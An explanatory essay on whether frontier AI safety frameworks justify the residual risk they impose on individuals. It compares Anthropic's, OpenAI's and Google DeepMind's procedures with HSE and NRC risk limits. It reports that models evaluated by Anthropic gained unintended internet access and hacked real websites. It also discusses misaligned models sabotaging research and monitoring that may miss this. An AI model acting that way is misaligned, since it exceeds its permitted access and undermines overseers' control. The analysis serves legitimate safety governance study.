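# Can frontier AI safety frameworks justify the residual risk they impose on individuals?

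## What residual risk is, and how the same total can fall on people differently

Frontier AI safety frameworks are documents in which the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models set out which dangers they test for, which safeguards they add and when they may release a model to the public. No safeguard works perfectly, so some danger remains. ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, defines residual risk as the risk left after treatment. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that its residual risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, imagine a company whose model adds 0.01% to the chance that someone malicious obtains a biological weapon. If such a weapon killed people, most of the victims would probably never have used the model, and nobody would have asked them whether the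 risk was worth taking. Can the company's reasons for releasing the model justify the risk to these people?

Risk imposition means exposing another person to a chance of harm through one's own action. It is extremely common, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) begins with the example of driving to work, when the brakes might fail and someone else might be hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates the risks people take for themselves from those others impose on them, and divides imposed risks by whether the person accepts them. AI produces all of these kinds of risk. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose has at least chosen to ask, while a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has made no such choice. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its guidance on AI risk that a system may harm people who are not its direct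 users.

The most common way to measure a risk to many people is expected harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over everyone exposed. If death is the only harm considered and each of N people has the same probability p of dying, the expected number of deaths is N × p. A 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety introduced this quantity into risk analysis and called it "risk". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is now the word's standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

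Individual risk is the chance that a given person comes to harm, usually over a year, and it depends on who that person is. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace and industrial safety, points out in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that an average of one hang-gliding death in twenty million across the whole nation is meaningless, because the people at risk are the ones who hang-glide. Societal risk is the chance of an event that harms many people, stated as the number of victims and the frequency. HSE also allows a broader sense, total damage multiplied by probability, but that is the same as expected harm, so the narrower sense is more useful here.

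A risk also looks different before and after the event. Judging it ex ante means looking at each person's prospects while the outcome is still unknown, and judging it ex post means looking at what actually happens to the people who come to harm. Suppose a clinic has nine doses of a medicine and ten patients who need it. If the patients draw lots, each has a nine-in-ten chance of treatment. If the clinic leaves out the oldest, nine are certain to be treated and one has no chance. The two procedures are the same ex post, because each leaves one patient untreated, but very different ex ante, because only the lottery gives every patient a chance.

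The oldest patient in the second procedure is an identified victim, someone the decision-maker can pick out when choosing. The lottery has only a statistical victim, because one patient will certainly go without but nobody yet knows which. The long-held finding in psychology that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones now looks weak. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, a well-known 2007 study of charitable donations, lists one replication, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no support for the effect. The distinction between identified and statistical victims doesn't depend on this effect, since it concerns what the decision-maker knows, and whether it matters morally is a separate dispute.

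### Four risks with the same total

Imagine four risks, each lasting a year.

In risk A, a billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. In risk B, 10,000 people each face an independent one-in-ten chance. In risk C, 1,000 people whose names are known will certainly die. In risk D, there is a one-in-eight-million chance that all eight billion people on Earth die together.

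| Risk | Individual risk for those exposed | Expected deaths | Likely number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000 (almost certainly between 900 and 1,100) |
| B | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | About 1,000 (almost certainly between 900 and 1,100) |
| C | Certain death | 1,000 | Exactly 1,000 |
| D | 1 in 8,000,000 | 1,000 | None; failing that, eight billion |

These cases are equal under a rule that counts only expected deaths, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds whether the individual fates are independent, as in A, or completely tied together, as in D. The expected total therefore doesn't reflect who carries the risk, or whether the victims die separately or all at once, but the spread of possible outcomes differs. The standard deviation of the death toll, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, is about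 32 in A, about 30 in B, zero in C and about 2.8 million in D.

Individual risk shows some of the differences that the total hides. HSE put the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about one in a million, and the risk of death by lightning at one in ten million. Each person in A runs a risk close to the first, and each person in D a risk close to the second. The people in B face a much higher risk. By HSE's figures, a British man of sixty had about a 1 in 65 chance of dying within the year from any cause, and the risk in B is more than six times that. But individual risk alone would rank D as the safest of the four, even though it is the only one that could end the human race. Societal risk is needed to distinguish D from the others, but it barely distinguishes between A, B and C, because each leaves about a thousand dead.

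Ex ante, then, A resembles D, since everyone exposed has excellent prospects. Ex post, A resembles C.

Minimising total expected deaths can favour the more concentrated risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed with exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so a rule that minimises them must choose the 0.9 risk to one person. Learning more about who is at risk makes no difference to such a rule either. Economic evaluation usually assumes that risks are small and similar across a population, and *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis (2007)* examines what changes when they are not. Social welfare stays the same if it is defined as the sum of everyone's expected utility, but the money value of reducing the risk, measured by the compensation that individuals would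 need, changes.

A defender of totals can reply that the sum should count more than deaths. The people in B would live through the year in dread. D would also prevent every later generation from existing. HSE lists further costs of a large accident, from abandoned land to political disruption, and would adjust the price of a life for society's extra aversion to losing many at once. A sum that includes such harms can distinguish the four cases. But all four have the same thousand expected deaths, so only the other harms distinguish them, and someone has to decide which of those to include and how much each should count.

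### Whether people see a difference

In experiments on choices of this sort, most people are not indifferent between options with the same total risk. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) collects the evidence. In one study, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine being a public health officer with too little serum for 100 islanders. The officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% chance of dying, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, but 52 of the 53 chose equal doses. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

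People stop agreeing when they compare one certain death with a risk spread over many. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether the certain loss of one person, not yet identified, was equivalent to a 1/N chance of death for each of N people. In their version with a hundred people, 100 of the 118 subjects approved of the certain sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of their 53 subjects preferred to spread the risk. Indifferent subjects would have no reason to favor either option, so these lopsided results in opposite directions suggest that people see a difference but don't agree on which option is worse.

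Whether deaths happen together can also matter, even when the expected total is the same. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, retold by Rheinberger and Treich, a family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective. Whether they fly together or separately, each member has a one-in-four chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought they should fly together, because that nearly removes the chance of bereavement. The US President and Vice President have an equally good reason to fly apart, since a single crash could otherwise kill both.

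Of 222 people asked about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. Across the studies, Rheinberger and Treich find more evidence against a special aversion to catastrophe than for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people should have this aversion. He considers a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths worse than the certainty of 200 deaths, because losing most of a country's population does far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people.

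These experiments are weak evidence for any ranking of A to D. The choices are hypothetical, most involve fewer than a thousand lives, and the wording can reverse the answers. In the most famous case, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. The studies do support the modest claim that people care about more than the total.

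### Three questions inside "acceptable"

Someone who calls a risk acceptable may be reporting that people accept it, claiming that they should, or exercising a power to decide for them. A sentence such as "the residual risk is acceptable" easily shifts between these meanings, and the law can be ambiguous in the same way. The EU's AI Act, in a passage that Koessler and colleagues quote, requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that leaves open who does the judging.

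Whether people accept a risk is a matter of fact, but it is hard to establish because their behaviour is a poor guide to what they think of imposed risks. When HSE revised its nuclear document in 1992, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads. People kept driving, but they benefited from it and could decide for themselves. HSE observed that the same people demand that the extra risks others impose be very low compared with the ones they choose. It therefore distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it stands. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE added that a risk may be tolerable to society as a whole without everyone agreeing to have it imposed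 on them.

Whether people should accept a risk is a moral question, so we cannot answer it by surveying whether they do. People may live with a danger because they have not heard of it or see no way out, and they may refuse one that is small, well controlled and greatly to their benefit. An average can also hide the higher risk that some people face. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1,510,000 across the whole population, a level that regulators often regard as broadly acceptable. But HSE found that the public remained concerned, particularly about landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and so put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

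A company that profits from a release could estimate its residual risk correctly, and weigh it sensibly against the benefits, and still lack the standing to decide for everyone else, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's agreement. Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. HSE, itself a regulator, went a little further and wrote that final judgements belong not to experts alone but to the people who have to bear the risks.

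Justifying a residual risk means answering the second and third questions; evidence on the first can help, but it cannot replace either answer. Koessler and colleagues say that every criterion for accepting risk may reflect some ethical viewpoint, which its users rarely make explicit. This is as true of the capability tests in company frameworks as of the numerical limits in safety law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* still lists how to determine risk acceptance among the field's unsolved problems.

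Moral philosophy offers several candidates for the missing viewpoint. On the simplest, a risk is acceptable if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, whoever receives them. Rights theories hold that each person has a claim not to be put at risk, and the question is what could override it. Other views make acceptability depend on agreement, either from each individual or from the public through institutions that can represent it. Another permits imposing a risk provided that the people who bear it are compensated. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would allow exposing a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Under contractualism, whose best-known form is T. M. Scanlon's, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Contractualists disagree about whether that person's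 objection should be based on her prospects beforehand or on the harm she ends up suffering. Francis, who has studied small risks to large numbers of people, criticizes the most popular versions of both answers.

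## How AI companies decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable. Most instead published capability thresholds. These are levels of AI ability, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A company tests its model against the threshold, adds safeguards if the model has reached it, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The frameworks describe the tests in far more detail than this final judgement.

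Companies rely on capability because it is easier to test than risk. Experts can grade a model's plan for growing a pathogen, but nobody can measure in the same way how many people would want such a plan, what else they would need, or how often they would get past the model's filters. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, a stated probability and severity of harm beyond which risk is unacceptable. The company would then use it to set capability thresholds and rely mainly on those to make decisions. Without a risk threshold, a company knows when to add safeguards but not how much risk is acceptable once they are in place.

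### Anthropic's procedure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Another threshold concerns misalignment, which roughly means an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend. This threshold applies to systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on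 them.

The remaining threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more hardware together normally amount to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled pace would amount to an 81-fold increase.

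For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the lower weapons threshold, it promises filters that screen conversations, vetting for users who are exempt from the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. The standard it recommends for the industry is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify "strong" or "significantly". It expects to meet this standard, but it declines to commit unconditionally to the industry recommendations as a whole.

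The policy used to be stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original version tied safeguards to an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The company abandoned that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

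Anthropic judges residual risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts first assess the absolute risk from each threat, which is the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards. They then give an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the risks and why. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given what others are doing anyway.

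Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a decision. Anthropic writes that the best system would probably instead have third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

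### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and known types of weapon "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that, because the risks were low, its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cited was being in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities": prioritising especially beneficial uses of AI, showing that safer practices are practical, and informing the world about the technology. The overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination take up less than a page of the report, which is more than a hundred pages long.

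Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses one of them, Model 2, heavily but does not plan to release it. Keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risks this report is about, since a misaligned model could sabotage the research it works on.

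The argument about misalignment starts from expected harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the document in detail, sets out the steps. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it already has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. The total risk is then the sum, over the three kinds, of

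probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz accepts that this formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic estimates them in words. It considers severe unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and thinks it would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm. There is no rule for multiplying these phrases, so the formula is useful for identifying which questions to ask but not for calculating the risk.

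Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In a review prompted by events at OpenAI, Anthropic had discovered that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz doubts that a company that missed this could be sure of noticing sabotage. He would call the risk at least low and perhaps medium, and he notes that nobody has strictly defined these terms. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still choose different ratings.

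The rating for automated research also rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. This is a serious problem for a framework built on capability thresholds, because once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test cannot measure how much better the next model is.

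An estimate of residual risk can also be wrong because the safeguards were not working. For almost a year, about 50,000 people paid to give feedback on Anthropic's models exchanged 133 million messages with them without the biological weapons filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about, and it retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The February report was meant to reassure people who were exposed to a risk that Anthropic had not considered.

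According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still concludes after these changes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits it lists include delaying the wide release of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, refusing some surveillance and weapons work, supporting safety laws and publishing information about risks. Mowshowitz credits the company for several of these, and for disclosing embarrassing failures that it could have hidden, but adds that "obviously they cannot be objective about this". Anthropic doesn't name a risk rating that would change its conclusion. Even if it judged the risk from the whole industry to be high, it could continue under its policy on the basis of marginal risk, with the approval of the board and the Trust.

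### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both of the August ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

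This agreement gives the public less protection than it seems to. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR's reviewers also saw examples, withheld from the published report, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much greater access for its review of automated research, including a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic treats as an early warning. Anthropic had decided that they had not. Crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable" under the policy, which can make outside review compulsory,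 so Anthropic's reading of an ambiguous result affects how closely others must check its work. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed the one for new weapons, and in July it clarified the one for research. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress would not be a sign of that. This reason is sensible, and companies need to be able to correct badly drawn thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that a commitment made in advance is meant to hold when it becomes inconvenient, and that changing one should be much harder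 than it is.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and Critical capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development as well.

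OpenAI's framework uses the word "sufficiently" in place of a risk threshold. A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm, how well the safeguards perform, and the risk that other companies' models already create. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. Two careful groups could weigh the same evidence and disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the framework gives no way to tell which was right.

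A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California law. Both thresholds define how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic, but neither specifies what probability of such an event OpenAI would accept.

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI released Astra in September, after the model had met the Critical threshold. Even at this highest capability level, whether the public would be exposed to the model depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards.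 OpenAI had also announced in August that it would rewrite the framework.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Some definitions refer to expected harm. A model reaches the manipulation level, for example, if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour so effectively that the company would reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind tests for warning signs before a model reaches a threshold. Once a model reaches a level relevant to misuse, the company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate before general release, but "manageable" is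 as open to interpretation as "sufficiently" or "low".

### Whether any framework gives a number

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison, supports the charge that companies avoid numerical limits. It assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. One of the most widespread gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance. Companies also generally failed to say which capabilities would make them pause development, or to search systematically for risks they had not thought of.

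A low score rates only the written framework, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Industries such as nuclear power have decades of data on component failures, but AI does not, so an AI framework will lose marks for lacking data that nobody has yet. The study also predates Anthropic's Risk Reports, which contain more about residual risk than any of the company's earlier policies required. But anyone can check whether a policy states a risk tolerance by reading it, and Anthropic's latest policy still doesn't state one.

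Some documents do contain numbers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a criterion for deployment that an outsider could test: its model must answer restricted questions, such as those about making weapons, less than one time in twenty. But this limits the model's behaviour in a test, and nobody can convert it into a chance of death without knowing who asks the questions and what they do with the answers.

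Anthropic's August report comes closer, because it estimates the probability of a catastrophe involving a new type of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given group would attempt it at 1–10%, the chance that the attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. The estimates for the whole threat run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would correspond to about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release.

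These figures describe a danger, but Anthropic gives no figure for its tolerance, meaning how large the danger may be before the company must stop. Although Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk", the decision depends on ratings given in words.

The companies' best defence is that the science is immature. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It gave a similar reason for not fixing a precise safety margin when it revised the policy in 2024. The weapons estimate shows the difficulty, since its highest value is 400 times its lowest. A limit between the two would not settle whether to go ahead, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that put the estimated risk just below the limit.

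Uncertainty about the risk is a good reason to distrust a numerical estimate, but a weaker reason for having no limit. How much risk people should have to bear is a question about values, and a company could answer it before it could measure the risk accurately. If the estimated range then extended above and below the limit, everyone would at least know that the company was releasing a model whose risk might be too high. Uncertainty also affects verbal ratings. Someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 20,000 has no firmer basis for calling it "low", and the word makes the uncertainty harder to see.

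### What the frameworks say about one person

Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large." This standard compares total benefits with total costs. Anthropic's policy sets no limit on the risk to any one person, gives the people exposed no way to consent or refuse, and provides no compensation if a catastrophe occurs. It also doesn't test whether the people who bear the risk share in the benefits. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks have the same gaps.

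Anthropic discusses distribution in other publications. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes the goal that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", and in it the company's president, Daniela Amodei, speaks of being accountable to the people AI affects. But the goal concerns only benefits, and those people have no role in the Risk Report procedure beyond reading the published version. The procedure formally involves staff, executives, the board, the Trust and expert reviewers.

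A company could reply that these omissions follow from the kind of risk the framework covers. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI could reach almost anyone, so there is no small group of neighbours to consult, as there might be around a chemical plant, and no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. Anthropic also says that it deals with less extreme harms through its usage policy and other research. This explains why the framework lacks a consent form, but not why it has no figure for individual risk, which is easy to work out once someone has estimated the total.

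Suppose a new biological weapon would kill 1 in 100 people. At the top of Anthropic's range, 1 in 50 per decade, the average person's chance of dying from such a weapon would be about 1 in 50,000 a year. That is twenty times the 1 in a million that HSE gave for a gas fire or explosion at home. At the bottom of the range, the chance would be 1 in 20 million a year, a twentieth of HSE's figure. Any one company's models would account for only part of this risk, and Anthropic doesn't estimate its share.

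## How law and safety regulation set limits on risk

Safety regulators outside AI have limited the risk to individuals for decades. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE describes three tests that regulators use. An equity-based test rests on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and it usually leads to a limit on the yearly risk anyone may bear. A utility-based test compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it would prevent. A technology-based test requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

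HSE found faults in all three tests: risk ceilings, cost-benefit comparisons and best-technology rules. Ceilings can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits puts no upper bound on the risk to any one person. A rule that always required the best technology would make furniture factories as clean as medicine factories. HSE therefore combines the tests. A ceiling rules out the highest risks, costs and benefits matter mainly below the ceiling, and good practice matters at every level of risk. In June 2025 HSE wrote that it did not intend to change the principles of this framework, although it was reviewing the guidelines its inspectors use.

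### Ceilings on individual risk

HSE sets the ceiling at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers. For members of the public exposed to a risk for the sake of society as a whole, it is 1 in 10,000. An activity that exceeds the relevant ceiling must become safer or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as "broadly acceptable" for both workers and the public. A risk between this level and the ceiling is tolerable only if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

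HSE justifies the lower figure by comparing it with the risks people already face. The background risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 per year, ten thousand times higher. HSE adds that many activities with this lower level of risk also save lives. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it also powers lighting, heating and life-support machines.

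The ceiling protects people less than the phrase "unconditional right" suggests. HSE calls its figures guidelines, based them on the activities that are hardest to control, and says that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,438 British construction workers died at work, so the risk even in this dangerous industry was less than a twentieth of the ceiling.

HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, and generally advises against a development if the yearly risk of death there would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the public ceiling. It does so because refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with making an existing site safer. This is sensible, but it means that people's protection depends partly on what it costs others to provide.

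The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its safety goals to the risks people already run. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. If other accidents killed 1 in 2,000 people a year, for example, the first goal would limit the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 1 in 2 million a year.

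A relative standard like this would, oddly, allow a country's nuclear plants to become more dangerous if its roads did. Because it uses an average, some people living near a plant could also face more than the stated risk. The goals are a policy statement that has influenced regulation, but the NRC does not enforce them as binding limits.

### The duty to go lower

Most British workplaces are already far below the ceiling, so the main constraint on them is the duty to reduce risk further, usually to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of this phrase comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous industries, acknowledges that HSE's guidelines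 do not define "gross".

Suppose a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year, and a new valve would halve the risk. The valve would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year. HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death was about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £50,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the valve only if it cost less than £50,000 a year. Under ALARP, the operator must install it even if it costs somewhat more, whether or not the operator can afford it.

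The £1 million means that the average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. HSE insists that it is not the price of a life. But the calculation depends on how many people are at risk. If the plant had only one neighbour, that person would face the same danger as before, but the valve would be worth only £5 a year, and almost any valve would cost grossly more than that.

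A lone neighbour therefore has to rely on the ceiling and on good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. For example, if good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if people use it only briefly.

American regulators are now reconsidering a similar duty. On July 1, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" with a graded approach. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that radiation dose limits would not change and that the proposal removes "unnecessary ambiguity". The NRC also proposed raising the limits on doses from the material that plants discharge. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *NRC Proposes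 to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public could receive more radiation so that the industry can save money. Keeping a dose limit unchanged would not prevent this, because exposure can rise a long way before it reaches the limit.

### Accidents that kill many at once

HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the risk at a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

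This criterion can rule out a plant that passes the test for individual risk. Suppose a plant has 1,000 neighbours and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 of them. If all the neighbours are equally exposed, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying each year, which is half the public ceiling. But the accident is five times as likely as HSE would tolerate. A second plant endangers only one person, but that person's 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year exceeds the public ceiling. Both plants are therefore intolerable, although the first would cause an average of one death every 20 years and the second an average of one every 5,000 years. A rule based only on expected deaths would treat the second plant as 250 times safer.

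### What AI law requires

The EU's AI Act covers harm to a single person but sets no numerical limit on the risk. Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen applicants for jobs or loans. The supplier must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and control those it cannot eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, gives no figure for what is acceptable.

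Article 9 does require suppliers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. These show whether a system performs well enough for its purpose, as an error rate might, but they need not limit anyone's chance of harm. Elsewhere in the Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to even one person's death or to a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

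Article 9 does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

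Other EU rules address "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must arise from a model's advanced capabilities and be able to spread at scale, so a danger to a few people would not normally count. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

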